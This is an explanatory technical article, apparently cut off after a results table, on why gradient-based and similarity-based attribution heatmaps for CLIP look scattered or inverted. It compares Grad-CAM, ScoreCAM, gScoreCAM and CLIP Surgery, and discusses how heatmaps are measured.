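# Why attribution heatmaps for CLIP are often scattered, and what they show about locating objects

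## How CLIP scores an image and how a heatmap is drawn from the score

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a model that OpenAI released in 2021 for measuring how well an image and a piece of text match. It is the standard example of a contrastive image-text model, which has one encoder for images and another for text and is trained to give matching image-caption pairs a higher similarity than mismatched ones. A user can label a photograph by comparing it with the names of several objects and choosing the best match, without training the model on those labels. Developers also use this similarity for image search, segmentation and image generation.

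The similarity is one number for the whole image and the whole text. To find out which part of the image produced it, researchers draw an attribution heatmap, which assigns each image location a share of the score. On CLIP these maps often look wrong. *A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found that some are scattered, with high values in many places unrelated to the named object, and some are inverted, with higher values on the background than on the object. The cause may be the heatmap formula, the way information moves between locations inside the model, or the training. The map may also be accurate, and the model may really use an object's surroundings. The first step in telling these explanations apart is to look at how the score is calculated.

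### Two encoders and one number

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. The image encoder turns an image into a single vector, and the text encoder turns a text into another vector of the same length. Each of these vectors is an embedding. The text encoder is a transformer, a network in which the pieces of a sequence (tokens) exchange information through a mechanism called attention, and its output at the marker that closes the text stands for the text as a whole. With $u$ for the image embedding and $t$ for the text embedding, the match score is their cosine similarity:

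$$s=\frac{u\cdot t}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert t\rVert}$$

The score depends only on the angle between the two vectors, so doubling the length of either vector doesn't change the score. This causes problems for heatmaps later on.

Training proceeds in batches of $N$ pairs, with $N$ = 32,768 for CLIP. Comparing every image in the batch with every text gives $N^2$ scores, of which $N$ belong to real pairs. If $s_{ij}$ is the score of image $i$ with text $j$, the contrastive loss is

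$$L=\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[-\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}-\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

The left-hand fraction is the probability of picking the right text for image $i$ from all the texts in the batch, and the right-hand fraction is the probability of picking the right image for text $i$. The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly a difference in cosine affects these probabilities. Radford and colleagues started it at 0.07, let training adjust it, and capped the multiplier $1/\tau$ at 100. At that cap, a caption whose cosine is 0.05 higher than another's is $e^5$, or about 148, times as probable, so small differences in the match score can decide which caption wins.

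CLIP's training loss uses one vector per image and has no term for location. Any visible feature that helps pick out the right caption lowers the loss, whether the feature is on the named object or next to it. If most pictures with "boat" in the caption also contain water, water is good evidence for "boat". Random square cropping, the only augmentation in CLIP's training, may add to this effect because a crop can remove the object while the caption stays the same.

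CLIP's training loss does not require the model to match parts of an image to words. The right caption has to beat the other captions in the batch, most of which concern other scenes, and a rough impression of a baseball field will often be enough for that. Zhou, Loy and Dai (2021), in *Extract Free Dense Labels from CLIP*, nevertheless argue that CLIP can match a caption such as one about a man at bat and a watching umpire only by dividing the image into parts and aligning the parts with the words. They support this by getting usable segmentations out of CLIP's internal features without further training. The segmentations are evidence that the features contain local information, but they don't establish whether the match score uses it place by place.

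### Two kinds of image encoder

CLIP comes with a choice of image encoder. One kind is a convolutional network, a modified ResNet, which slides small filters over the image and ends with a grid of feature vectors. For a ResNet-50 and an input of 224 by 224 pixels the grid has 7 by 7 positions. An ordinary ResNet would average the vectors over the grid. Radford and colleagues replaced the average with attention pooling, which takes a weighted sum. In a slightly simplified form that Zhou and colleagues give (it leaves out the division of the channels into several attention heads), the image embedding is

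$$u=\sum_p a_p\,c_p,\qquad a_p=\frac{\exp(q\cdot k_p/C)}{\sum_r \exp(q\cdot k_r/C)}$$

Here $p$ runs over the positions and $C$ is a constant. Each position has a key $k_p$, which is used to compute its weight $a_p$, and a content vector $c_p$, which is the attention layer's value vector after the final linear layer. The query $q$ comes from the average of all positions, so each position's weight depends on the rest of the image.

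The other kind is a vision transformer, or ViT. It cuts the image into square patches and keeps a vector, called a patch token, for each one. At the same input size, ViT-B/32 has a grid of 7 by 7 patches, ViT-B/16 has 14 by 14, and ViT-L/14 has 16 by 16. An extra vector, the class token, gathers information from all the patches at each layer. CLIP projects the final class token into the shared space and uses the result as the image embedding.

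The match score does not depend on the patch tokens of the final layer. Replacing them all with zeros would leave the score unchanged, so the gradient of the score with respect to them (the rate at which the score changes when they change slightly) is exactly zero. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) note this in *Grad-ECLIP*, where they apply gradient-based heatmaps to CLIP, and therefore read the patch tokens one layer earlier. Those tokens still affect the score because the class token collects information from them in its last attention step.

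Patch tokens are not cleanly tied to their positions in the image even at earlier layers. In the twelve-layer ViT-B, they have exchanged information eleven times before the last layer, so each token can carry content from anywhere in the image. The class token also reaches the last layer with information from earlier layers, and a residual connection adds this to the output of the last attention step. A heatmap of that step alone leaves out what the earlier layers contributed.

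### When a class score is a sum over places

Heatmaps of this family began with a type of network for which the bookkeeping is exact. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, took convolutional classifiers that end in average pooling followed by one linear layer. Write $A_p^k$ for the activation of channel $k$ at position $p$ in the last convolutional layer, and $w_k$ for the weight that links channel $k$ to the class in question. Leaving out the constant that turns a sum into an average, the score of the class is

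$$S=\sum_k w_k\Big(\sum_p A_p^k\Big)=\sum_p M_p,\qquad M_p=\sum_k w_k A_p^k$$

The derivation only swaps the order of two sums. The values $M_p$, one for each grid position, form the class activation map and add up exactly to the class score.

The method worked well on such networks. For the class "brushing teeth" the map highlighted the toothbrush, and for "cutting trees" the chainsaw. One of the networks, trained without bounding boxes, had a localisation error of 37.1% on the ImageNet challenge using a hand-made rule for choosing boxes, compared with 34.2% for a fully supervised AlexNet. However, the map is exact only for positions in the last layer. Each unit there responds to a pattern within a wider region of the input, so the map shows where evidence enters the sum but not which pixels produced it.

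In CLIP the derivation breaks at two points, pooling and normalisation. Attention pooling replaces equal weights by weights that vary with the image. That alone would still leave a sum, because for one given image the weights $a_p$ are just numbers. Dividing by the length of $u$ also leaves a sum if one treats the length as a number, and the share of position $p$ is then $a_p\,(c_p\cdot\hat t)/\lVert u\rVert$, where the hat marks a vector scaled to length one. But neither the weights nor the length stay put when something in the image changes. The gradient of the match score takes the change in length into account:

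$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial u}=\frac{1}{\lVert u\rVert}\left(\hat t-s\,\hat u\right)$$

This vector is perpendicular to $u$ because stretching $u$ doesn't change the score. So if we compute the positions' shares with this gradient and hold the attention weights fixed, the shares always add up to zero. In a class activation map, they add up to the score.

An example with invented figures shows how much this matters. Suppose two positions contribute the vectors (3, 0) and (1, 4) to the image embedding, and the text embedding points along (1, 0). The image embedding is (4, 4) and the match score is 0.71. With the length held fixed, the positions' shares are 0.53 and 0.18, so both seem to support the match. But removing the second position leaves an embedding of (3, 0), which points the same way as the text, and the score rises to 1. The second position was therefore lowering the score. The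 gradient gives the correct signs, with shares of 0.27 and −0.27. In an ordinary linear classifier, a position with a positive share can only raise the score for its class, but in CLIP a position whose share is positive with the length held fixed can lower the score by turning the image embedding away from the text.

Vision transformers depart further from a sum over places because they add the residual connection just described, a feed-forward network after the attention step, and another normalisation before the projection. None of these steps commutes with that sum the way average pooling does.

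### Grad-CAM, and what averaging removes

Most networks do not end in average pooling and a linear layer, and for them Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, proposed a substitute that needs only gradients. Take any number $y$ that the network computes and any layer with channels $A^k$ over $Z$ positions. Average the gradient of $y$ over the positions to get one weight per channel, then add up the channels with those weights:

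$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_p\frac{\partial y}{\partial A_p^k},\qquad L_p=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_k A_p^k\Big)$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero, so only positions with a positive sum remain. For CLIP, $y$ is the match score between an image and a chosen text.

In the architecture for which the class activation map is exact, a channel's gradient is the same at every position, so averaging it loses nothing and Grad-CAM gives the same map up to a constant factor. In other networks, the gradient varies by position. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) showed that averaging then discards the information that a channel raised the score at one position and lowered it at another. Each channel can contribute only its own spatial pattern, multiplied by a single positive or negative weight. HiResCAM instead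 multiplies gradient and activation at each position before summing over channels.

In an example with four positions and two channels, channel 1 has activations (3, 0, 0, 3) and gradients (0.4, 0, 0, −0.4). Channel 2 has activations (1, 1, 1, 1) and a gradient of 0.1 everywhere. The gradients of channel 1 average to zero, so Grad-CAM drops that channel and returns 0.1 at all four positions. Gradient times activation gives 3 × 0.4 + 0.1 = 1.3 at the first position, 0.1 at the two in the middle, and 3 × (−0.4) + 0.1 = −1.1 at the last. Grad-CAM therefore doesn't show the network's strong positive response to the first position.

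Changing one number in this example also produces the other faults. The table shows both maps before the ReLU for different values of the gradient of channel 1 at position 4.

| Gradient of channel 1 at position 4 | Grad-CAM | Gradient times activation |
|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | (1.3, 0.1, 0.1, −1.1) |
| −0.2 | (0.25, 0.1, 0.1, 0.25) | (1.3, 0.1, 0.1, −0.5) |
| −0.6 | (−0.05, 0.1, 0.1, −0.05) | (1.3, 0.1, 0.1, −1.7) |

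At −0.2, Grad-CAM gives the same high value to position 1, which raises the score, and position 4, which lowers it. At −0.6, the map is inverted. The two middle positions have the highest values, and the ReLU sets position 1 to zero. Gradient times activation peaks at position 1 in all three rows.

In CLIP, we should expect a single channel to have positive gradients at some positions and negative gradients at others. A feature also affects how much attention its position gets. More attention raises the score if the position matches the text and lowers it if the position conflicts with the text, so the same feature can have opposite effects at two positions.

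Draelos and Carin prove that gradient times activation recovers the locations a model used, but only for convolutional networks that end in a single fully connected layer, and only at the last convolutional layer. They say that this guarantee does not extend to other architectures, so it does not cover CLIP, which uses attention pooling and a cosine. For CLIP, both formulas are estimates from small changes and need to be checked against what happens when a region actually changes.

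### Maps without gradients

A patch similarity map compares each patch token directly with the text embedding, without using a gradient. Researchers now usually send the final patch tokens through the same normalisation and projection as the class token, take the cosine of each with the embedding of a prompt such as "a photo of a dog", and enlarge the resulting grid to the size of the image, as *Sparse Attention for Dense Open-Vocabulary Prediction in CLIP* (2026) describes. A common variant, which goes back to Zhou and colleagues' MaskCLIP method, removes the mixing between positions in the last attention layer and keeps only each position's value vector. These maps take little compute, but they are only loosely related to the match score, because a vision transformer's final patch tokens play no part in it. Zhao and colleagues object that such a map may highlight features that did not contribute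 to the prediction.

Attention maps show how heavily the class token weights each image patch, either in the last layer or combined across all layers by a procedure called rollout. They do not depend on the text, so "dog" and "cat" produce the same map for a given image. Relevance methods make the map depend on the text by combining attention with gradients of the score.

Masking methods use only the model's inputs and outputs. They cover parts of the image, recompute the score, and rate each part by how much the score drops when it is covered. This requires running the model many times per image, and the result depends on the size of the masks and on what replaces the covered pixels.

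### Rescaling and the map of an absent object

Nearly every published heatmap has also been rescaled so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1. The software subtracts the map's lowest value from the value at every position, then divides by the range. Li and colleagues include this step in their definition of CLIP's similarity map, and it is standard for Grad-CAM too.

Rescaling removes information about how large the differences between values were. Raw values of (0.201, 0.200, 0.200, 0.199) become (1, 0.5, 0.5, 0), and so do raw values of (0.9, 0.5, 0.5, 0.1). Any map that is not constant therefore has a bright peak somewhere. If the prompt is "giraffe" and the photograph shows a kitchen, whichever position scores slightly above the rest turns deep red. Because each map has its own scale, colours cannot be compared between maps for different prompts.

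The brightness of a map also doesn't show how high the score was. Selvaraju and colleagues made small changes to a photograph of a dog and a cat that led an ordinary classifier to label it "airliner" with a probability above 0.9999, while the probabilities of the two animals fell below one in a quadrillion. The Grad-CAM maps for the animals still highlighted the animals. The team took this as a sign of robustness, which is a fair conclusion about the maps, but it also means that a map can be clean and well placed for a class the model has almost ruled out.

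### Measuring a map

Some measures compare a heatmap with the object's true outline. One is intersection over union (IoU), which counts a pixel as highlighted if its value is above a threshold. IoU is the area that is both highlighted and part of the object, divided by the area that is either. A perfect match scores 1 and no overlap scores 0.

IoU depends heavily on the threshold, and authors often choose the one that gives the best result. Draelos and Carin searched for the best threshold separately for each method, class and model, and *Sparse Attention for Dense Open-Vocabulary Prediction in CLIP* reports the best background threshold on one of its datasets. The baseline also varies with the size of the object, because a map that highlights the entire image gets an IoU equal to the object's share of the image. In the datasets used in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve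 Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026), that share averages 29.7% for photographs of pets and 1.4% for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. For the pets, an IoU of 0.3 would be barely better than highlighting the whole image, but it would be a very good result for the X-rays.

Box accuracy is a less detailed measure. The evaluator thresholds the map, draws a rectangle around the largest connected patch, and counts a success if its IoU with the annotated rectangle is high enough, by convention at least 0.5. The threshold was 20% of the map's maximum for the class activation map and 15% for Grad-CAM. The ImageNet challenge also requires the right label, so its localisation error includes classification mistakes. Grad-CAM on the classifier VGG-16 had a localisation error of 56.51%, and the classifier's own error was 30.38%, so the box was right in about 62% of the correctly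 labelled images.

The pointing game scores a heatmap by its highest pixel alone. If that pixel falls on the named object, it counts as a hit, and accuracy is the number of hits divided by the total of hits and misses. A map that is mostly noise can therefore still score a hit. The usual game only names objects that are in the image, so it doesn't test how a map responds to an absent object. Selvaraju and colleagues added this test in a variant where a label is rejected if the map's highest raw value stays below a threshold, and a correct rejection counts as a hit. Grad-CAM reached 70.58% in this version, against 60.30% for an earlier method.

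The most useful measure for inverted maps is Li and colleagues' foreground-background score contrast, which is the average value of the rescaled map on the object minus its average value on the background, expressed on a scale from −100% to 100%. A negative score means the map's values are higher on the background than on the object, on average. IoU is never negative and can be equally low for a scattered map and an inverted one, so it can't show that a map is inverted.

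The remaining measures need no outline. They test faithfulness, which is how well a heatmap predicts the change in the score when parts of the image are removed or restored. For deletion, the evaluator removes pixels in order of their heatmap value, highest first, and tracks the model's performance. A faithful map makes performance drop quickly, so a low average is good. Insertion starts from an image without content and restores the pixels in the same order, and a high average is good. Zhao and colleagues use 100 steps of 0.5% of the pixels, so their deletion curve stops when half of the image is gone. They subtract the deletion average from the insertion average to get a single figure.

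Their ImageNet test measures how accurately CLIP chooses among 1,000 class names. The match score could fall a long way without changing that accuracy if the scores of the rival classes fell with it. An image with parts removed is also unlike the images the model was trained on, and Cedro and Chlebus point out that this shift can muddle the results of any removal test.

Even before CLIP, it was unclear how well Grad-CAM passes such a test. Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM heatmaps for an ordinary classifier with the effect of covering image patches one at a time. Across 2,510 images, they found a weak rank correlation of 0.254, where 1 would be full agreement. They claimed that Grad-CAM was more faithful than the class activation map because the latter's correlation was only 0.208.

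### Localisation, reliance, binding and grounding

A heatmap can overlap the object more while being less faithful to the model. Draelos and Carin compared the two gradient formulas on classifiers for which gradient times activation is provably exact. Grad-CAM, the less faithful of the two, averages the gradients, which spreads the highlight over more of the object. It had the higher overall IoU, at 31.8% against 29.1% on one network and 29.4% against 28.9% on the other. Online workers who were shown pairs of maps also judged Grad-CAM to be better focused on the object for most classes, by 80% to 13% for sofas.

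From this they rightly conclude that nobody should use IoU to judge whether an explanation is correct. If a model recognises trains by the tracks, a correct map highlights the tracks and scores badly. They also hold that only a mathematical proof can establish faithfulness. No such proof exists for CLIP, so by that standard nothing could be said about whether its maps are faithful. Intervention tests are imperfect, but they do provide some evidence. They also read the low IoU of their exact maps as a sign that the models used the background to some extent. That is less certain because, as they mention, classifiers tend to respond to small, distinctive parts of an object, and a map confined to a dog's head has a low IoU too.

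A photograph of a black dog next to a white cat on a lawn, paired with the phrase "a black dog", helps distinguish four claims.

A heatmap localises the dog when its high values overlap the dog. IoU, box accuracy, the pointing game and the score contrast all measure localisation, which can fail even when a model's predictions are excellent. Cedro and Chlebus tested 11 ordinary classifiers with five heatmap methods and found that some predicted well even though almost none of the highlighted area fell within the annotated region. Those figures alone don't show whether the models used something outside that region or the heatmaps were inaccurate.

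A claim that the model relies on a region can be tested by changing that region. If painting over the dog lowers the score for "a black dog", and painting over an equally large piece of lawn does not, then the score relies on the dog's region. This test doesn't require a heatmap, though one may suggest which regions to try. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a classifier to tell doctors from nurses, and its heatmaps suggested that it responded to faces and hair. They then found that 78% of the doctors in the training images were men and 93% of the nurses were women. Evidence for what the heatmaps suggested came from retraining the classifier on balanced images, which raised accuracy on a more even test set from 82% to 90%.

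Binding means tying an attribute or a relation to the right object when several are present. For the photograph, a model that binds scores "a black dog and a white cat" higher than "a white dog and a black cat". A model that only registers the presence of dog, cat, black and white cannot distinguish the two captions. Its heatmap might still fall neatly on the dog, and its score might still drop when the dog is covered, so success at both localisation and reliance does not establish binding.

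Grounding, the strongest of the four claims, is that the score for a phrase depends on the object the phrase names, at its location in the image. Testing this for "a black dog" requires one comparison in which another dark shape replaces the dog, and another in which the dog stays but its colour moves to the cat. Removing the dog and seeing the score drop isn't enough, because the score would also drop if any dark shape in that spot had been sufficient.

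## Grad-CAM on the convolutional CLIP in the gScoreCAM experiments

Grad-CAM gives each channel of a network a single weight, its gradient averaged over the whole image. In 2022, *gScoreCAM*, by Chen, Li and colleagues, reported an early systematic test of how well this works on CLIP. The main model was RN50x16, an enlarged ResNet-50 whose last convolutional layer has 3,072 channels on a 12 by 12 grid. Later research on CLIP heatmaps has mostly moved to vision transformers, but these experiments still help in finding the cause of bad maps, because several of the methods combine the same channels of the same model and differ only in the weights. If one of these maps lands on the object and another misses it, the model's features can't be the only reason for the miss.

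### Replacing the gradient with a match score

Chen and colleagues built on ScoreCAM, which Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) proposed for ordinary classifiers in *Score-CAM*. Wang and colleagues wanted to know how much the region where a channel is active adds to the score, and found that this can disagree with the channel's gradient. In one example, they showed a classifier only the region marked by each of three channels in turn, and the channel with the highest Grad-CAM weight raised the class score the least.

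ScoreCAM measures the effect of each region directly:

1. The model processes the image once, and the software stores every channel's map from the last convolutional layer.
2. The software enlarges each map to the size of the image and uses it as a mask. The image stays visible where the channel is active and goes dark elsewhere.
3. The model processes each masked image, which gives one score per channel for the chosen prompt.
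4. A softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the heatmap is the sum of the channel maps with those weights.

With $x$ for the image, $m_k$ for the mask from channel $k$ and $f$ for the score, the value at position $p$ is

$$M_p=\sum_k w_k A_p^k,\qquad w_k=\frac{e^{f(x\odot m_k)}}{\sum_j e^{f(x\odot m_j)}}$$

where $\odot$ multiplies image and mask pixel by pixel.

Scaling up the scores makes the weights more selective. Suppose three masks leave a dog, a lawn and the sky visible, and the masked images have cosines of 0.28, 0.24 and 0.20 with "dog". A softmax of these cosines gives weights of 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, so the heatmap would be close to a plain average of the channels. Multiplying the cosines by 100 first, the highest multiplier CLIP's training allowed, gives weights of about 0.98, 0.02 and 0.0003. ScoreCAM's results on CLIP are very different from those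 of equal weights, which suggests that the scores included such a multiplier.

ScoreCAM is slow because it runs RN50x16 3,073 times for one image and one prompt. This took 55.75 seconds on a single graphics card, compared with 0.21 seconds for Grad-CAM. Chen and colleagues proposed gScoreCAM, which ranks the 3,072 channels by their mean gradient and applies the masking and weighting only to the top 300. This cut the time to 7.40 seconds. Grad-CAM uses the same mean gradient as a channel's weight, so gScoreCAM picks the channels that Grad-CAM would weight most heavily, then replaces those weights with scores from masked images.

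### Accuracy on COCO and ImageNet-v2

Most of the tests used two sets of photographs, COCO and ImageNet-v2. COCO shows everyday scenes, often with several kinds of object, while most ImageNet-v2 pictures have one main object near the middle. The prompt was the name of the class. The COCO figure is box accuracy at the usual IoU of 0.5, with a threshold the software picked automatically for each heatmap. The ImageNet-v2 figure is the average of the success rates at IoU levels of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, each with the threshold that gave the best result.

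| Method on RN50x16 | COCO (%) | ImageNet-v2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 11.59 | 38.90 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 9.68 | 44.15 |
| RISE (random masks, weighted by score) | 7.26 | 41.39 |
| ScoreCAM (all 3,072 channels) | 20.43 | 57.78 |
| gScoreCAM (top 300 channels) | 20.83 | 56.61 |
| Score weights on 300 random channels | 18.55 | 55.12 |

The ImageNet-v2 scores are less impressive when compared with a heatmap that ignores the image. In *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) tested a bright blob in the centre of every picture, and Chen and colleagues quote its accuracy as 52.5%. Grad-CAM scores 13.6 points below that and ScoreCAM only 5.3 points above it, so most of ScoreCAM's apparent success may come from photographers putting their subject in the middle.

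COCO is a better test because its objects vary more in size and position. There, the score-based methods were nearly twice as accurate as Grad-CAM, although even gScoreCAM missed about four boxes in five. The choice of threshold doesn't explain the difference. The appendix to *gScoreCAM* (2022) reports that searching for the best single threshold for each method on training images gave Grad-CAM 11.95%, ScoreCAM 20.74% and gScoreCAM 20.27%. This reverses the order of the last two, so gScoreCAM's lead of 0.4 points on COCO is weak evidence that it is more accurate than ScoreCAM. Grad-CAM was also much less accurate than gScoreCAM on a smaller convolutional CLIP, RN50x4, with 9.86% against 22.17%.

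Overlap fell for every method as scenes became more crowded, but it fell least for gScoreCAM. Chen and colleagues sorted images into groups with 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9 classes, using only images with one instance of each class. In scenes with at least four classes, gScoreCAM's median IoU was about 0.03 higher than ScoreCAM's and 0.07 to 0.10 higher than Grad-CAM's. The drop could come from interference by the other objects or from object size, since objects in crowded scenes tend to be smaller and a high IoU is harder to reach on a small object. The team tested object size separately and found that gScoreCAM did best on small objects and ScoreCAM on large ones. They didn't vary the number of classes while holding size constant, so the results can't separate the two causes.

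Grad-CAM also did poorly on large targets. The appendix includes a test on ten kinds of scenery, such as sky, sea and road, which cover 17.5% of the image on average, so highlighting the entire image would give an IoU of about 0.175. On RN50x16, Grad-CAM averaged 0.141, ScoreCAM 0.190 and gScoreCAM 0.216.

### Channels that respond to many things

Chen and colleagues suggest that CLIP's heatmaps are noisy because its channels respond to many different details, including written text. If a channel responds to tennis rackets, tennis courts and the word "tennis", its map can light up in several places, and adding up thousands of such maps could produce a scattered heatmap.

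Good evidence supports the first half of this explanation. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, studied the last convolutional layer of four CLIP models, where each "neuron" is one channel. One neuron responds to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him, spiders, and the written word "spider". Another responds to the colour yellow and to images of the words "banana" and "lemon". Neurons also respond more weakly to things associated with their main subject. For example, a "morning" neuron is active for pictures of breakfast. Some neurons respond to several topics that seem to share only a sound or spelling, such as Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip.

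However, Goh and colleagues judged 76% of a sample of 50 neurons to be interpretable. They judged only 18% to respond to several unrelated things, and could not make sense of the remaining 6%. Many of CLIP's channels therefore have a single topic. This may not help a heatmap much, because such a channel can still be active at the object, at a related object and at a sign with the object's name on it.

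Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, split RN50x16's image embedding into the contributions of individual neurons. When they restricted each neuron's contribution to one direction, ImageNet accuracy fell from 70.7% to 66.9%. When they also split each contribution by the attention heads in the pooling layer that follows, one direction per neuron-head pair was enough to keep the full 70.7%. One neuron, for example, responds to butterflies in general, but its contribution through one particular head is largest for clothing with butterflies on it. Some neuron-head pairs still responded to unrelated things. Grad-CAM gives each channel a single weight for all heads, so it can't distinguish a channel's contributions through different heads.

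The second half of the explanation, that these channels make the maps bad, fits Chen and colleagues' data less well. Grad-CAM and ScoreCAM add up the same 3,072 channels, yet ScoreCAM is 8.8 points better on COCO. Discarding nine tenths of the channels adds only another 0.4 points on COCO and lowers the score on ImageNet-v2 by 1.2. With score weights, 300 channels drawn at random reach 18.55% on COCO, 60% more than Grad-CAM gets from all of them. If the mixture of topics were the main problem, a random sample of the same mixture should do badly.

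It probably does well because ScoreCAM can use a channel that has no consistent meaning, as long as the channel is active in a useful place in the image. A channel for butterflies and kites may happen to outline a bird, and the masked image will then get a high match score for "bird". Among 300 channels, a few will usually be like this. The shape of the masks matters too, since RISE also weights masks by score but draws them at random, and it reached only 7.26% on COCO with 8,001 runs of the model per map.

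Chen and colleagues also compared the weights. They measured how well each channel's map overlaps the object, averaged this over a range of thresholds, and then took the mean over all channels using each method's weights. Equal weights gave 0.0380, Grad-CAM 0.0390 and ScoreCAM 0.0881, so Grad-CAM's weights were barely better than equal ones. The best channel had an IoU of 0.76 with the object, against 0.145 for a random one. Choosing the best of 3,072 maps by comparing them with the known object inflates that score, but the result still suggests that well-placed maps were available and that Grad-CAM did not give them more weight.

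Part of this weakness also appears outside CLIP. Wang and colleagues tested VGG-16, an ordinary classifier, by hiding half of each image according to its heatmap. The probability of the class fell by 47.8% on average with Grad-CAM and 31.5% with ScoreCAM. In a software description reproduced on Replicate, the *gScoreCAM* team calls CLIP's channels very noisy compared with those of an ordinary ResNet-50, but the team's paper reports no measurement of that difference.

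### Negative weights and smooth maps

About 47% of Grad-CAM's channel weights on RN50x16 were negative. Averaged over 4,000 random samples, the map before the ReLU was negative at every position. This helps explain why so little of the image stays highlighted after the ReLU, which the appendix also reports.

Negative weights are expected when the score is a cosine, because the positions' shares computed from its gradient add up to zero. If CLIP's attention pooling were a plain average without learned offsets, the Grad-CAM values would also add up to zero. Channel activations are never negative, so some weights would have to be negative to balance the positive ones, even if the channels were clean. This simplified model can't produce an average map that is negative everywhere, so the attention weights or the learned offsets must lower the values further, but Chen and colleagues' data don't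 show which.

Removing the negative gradients is not enough to repair the maps. Grad-CAM++, which builds its channel weights from positive gradients only according to *FD-CAM* (2022), did better than Grad-CAM on ImageNet-v2 (44.15%) but worse on COCO (9.68%). The direct comparison of weights also supports this. It discarded Grad-CAM's negative weights before averaging, and the remaining weights still did little better than equal weights. Chen and colleagues treat the figure for these remaining weights as an upper bound for Grad-CAM. That claim is too strong, because subtracting a channel that covers the background can improve a map, and their calculation leaves out this improvement.

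The same experiments show that a map can look tidy but highlight the wrong place. Chen and colleagues measured noise by total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Lower values mean a smoother map.

| Method | Mean total variation |
|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1,745 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 1,500 |
| ScoreCAM | 1,363 |
| gScoreCAM | 1,301 |
| Grad-CAM | 885 |

Grad-CAM had the smoothest maps, as measured by total variation, but only about half the localisation accuracy of ScoreCAM on COCO. Total variation adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it is low for a map that is zero nearly everywhere and zero for a blank one. ScoreCAM's weights are all positive, so every channel adds to the map and no channel cancels another. This makes its maps broader and rougher, though they overlap the object more often.

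A cleaner map isn't necessarily more faithful. In one COCO picture, ScoreCAM highlighted both a tennis racket and the court, and its box had an IoU of zero with the racket. gScoreCAM highlighted the racket and reached 0.649. Chen and colleagues count this as an improvement, and it is one for locating the racket. But if the court alone gives a high match with "racket", then ScoreCAM's map correctly included the court, and gScoreCAM's left out something that raises the score.

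The accuracy figures from the gScoreCAM experiments can't show whether a tenth of the channels can account for CLIP's score, because they all compare maps with annotated objects. There is also reason to doubt that it can. Bu and Gandelsman kept a fixed top tenth of the neurons and replaced the contributions of the rest with their averages. Accuracy was nearly 38 points lower than when they kept a tenth of the neuron-head pairs. The comparison is loose because gScoreCAM chooses its channels anew for each image, but getting a better map by discarding 2,772 channels is no evidence that the model doesn't need them.

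### The apple labelled "iPod"

Chen and colleagues also used gScoreCAM to reinterpret a well-known failure of CLIP. Goh and colleagues had stuck handwritten labels on objects to see whether the words would change the model's answer. CLIP assigned a photograph of an apple without a label 85.6% for "Granny Smith" and 0.4% for "iPod". When the apple had a paper label that read "iPod", "Granny Smith" fell to 0.1% and "iPod" rose to 99.7%.

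The gScoreCAM maps for "Granny Smith", "iPod" and the background differed. Chen and colleagues concluded that CLIP could tell the apple, the iPod and the background apart, and that it gave the wrong answer only because the picture contained several objects and the task allowed one label.

The percentages are compatible with part of this, because they exaggerate small differences in the match score. With a multiplier of 100, the first pair of figures means that "Granny Smith" led by a cosine similarity of about 0.05, and the second that "iPod" led by about 0.07. The match with "Granny Smith" may hardly have changed when the label was added. The maps also show that the choice of prompt affects which region is highlighted, so the method doesn't just mark whatever stands out in the picture.

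But the picture contains an apple and a piece of paper with "iPod" written on it, not an actual iPod. A map for "iPod" that falls on the paper is evidence that the written word raised the score. It can't show that CLIP distinguishes the word from the device, and Goh and colleagues' larger tests give reason to doubt that it reliably does. When they overlaid the word "trash" on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, changing 7.59% of the pixels on average, a classifier trained on the features of RN50x4 chose "waste container" for 95.4% of them.

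A separate map for each prompt is also weak evidence that the model has recognised a separate object, since even a prompt for something absent from the photograph would produce a map with a peak. Chen and colleagues' example would be stronger if it included such a prompt as a control, and if a real iPod were placed next to the label to test which of the two the map for "iPod" highlights more strongly.

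## Patch similarity maps that favour the background in CLIP Surgery

Averaged gradients can't be the only reason for CLIP's bad heatmaps, because patch similarity maps use no gradients and are usually inverted, favouring the background over the object. Li and colleagues (preprint 2023, journal version 2025) measured how common this is and proposed CLIP Surgery, a set of changes to the calculation that corrects the inversion without retraining the model.

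With $z_p$ for the projected output vector at position $p$ and $t$ for the text embedding, the raw map and its rescaled version are

$$m_p=\frac{z_p\cdot t}{\lVert z_p\rVert\,\lVert t\rVert},\qquad M_p=\frac{m_p-\min_r m_r}{\max_r m_r-\min_r m_r}$$

In a vision transformer, $z_p$ comes from a final patch token. In a convolutional CLIP, it comes from the attention pooling layer, which can produce an output for each grid position as well as the pooled output. Li and colleagues computed $t$ by putting the class name into 85 prompt templates and averaging the embeddings.

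They then computed the foreground-background score contrast for five encoders on four datasets. All twenty figures were negative.

| Encoder | ImageNet-S50 (%) | VOC 2012 (%) | PASCAL Context (%) | COCO 2017 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | −26.50 | −27.88 | −14.02 | −19.17 |
| ResNet-101 | −23.30 | −23.48 | −9.90 | −17.31 |
| ViT-B/32 | −21.86 | −24.06 | −17.68 | −21.02 |
| ViT-B/16 | −18.84 | −19.86 | −16.73 | −23.37 |
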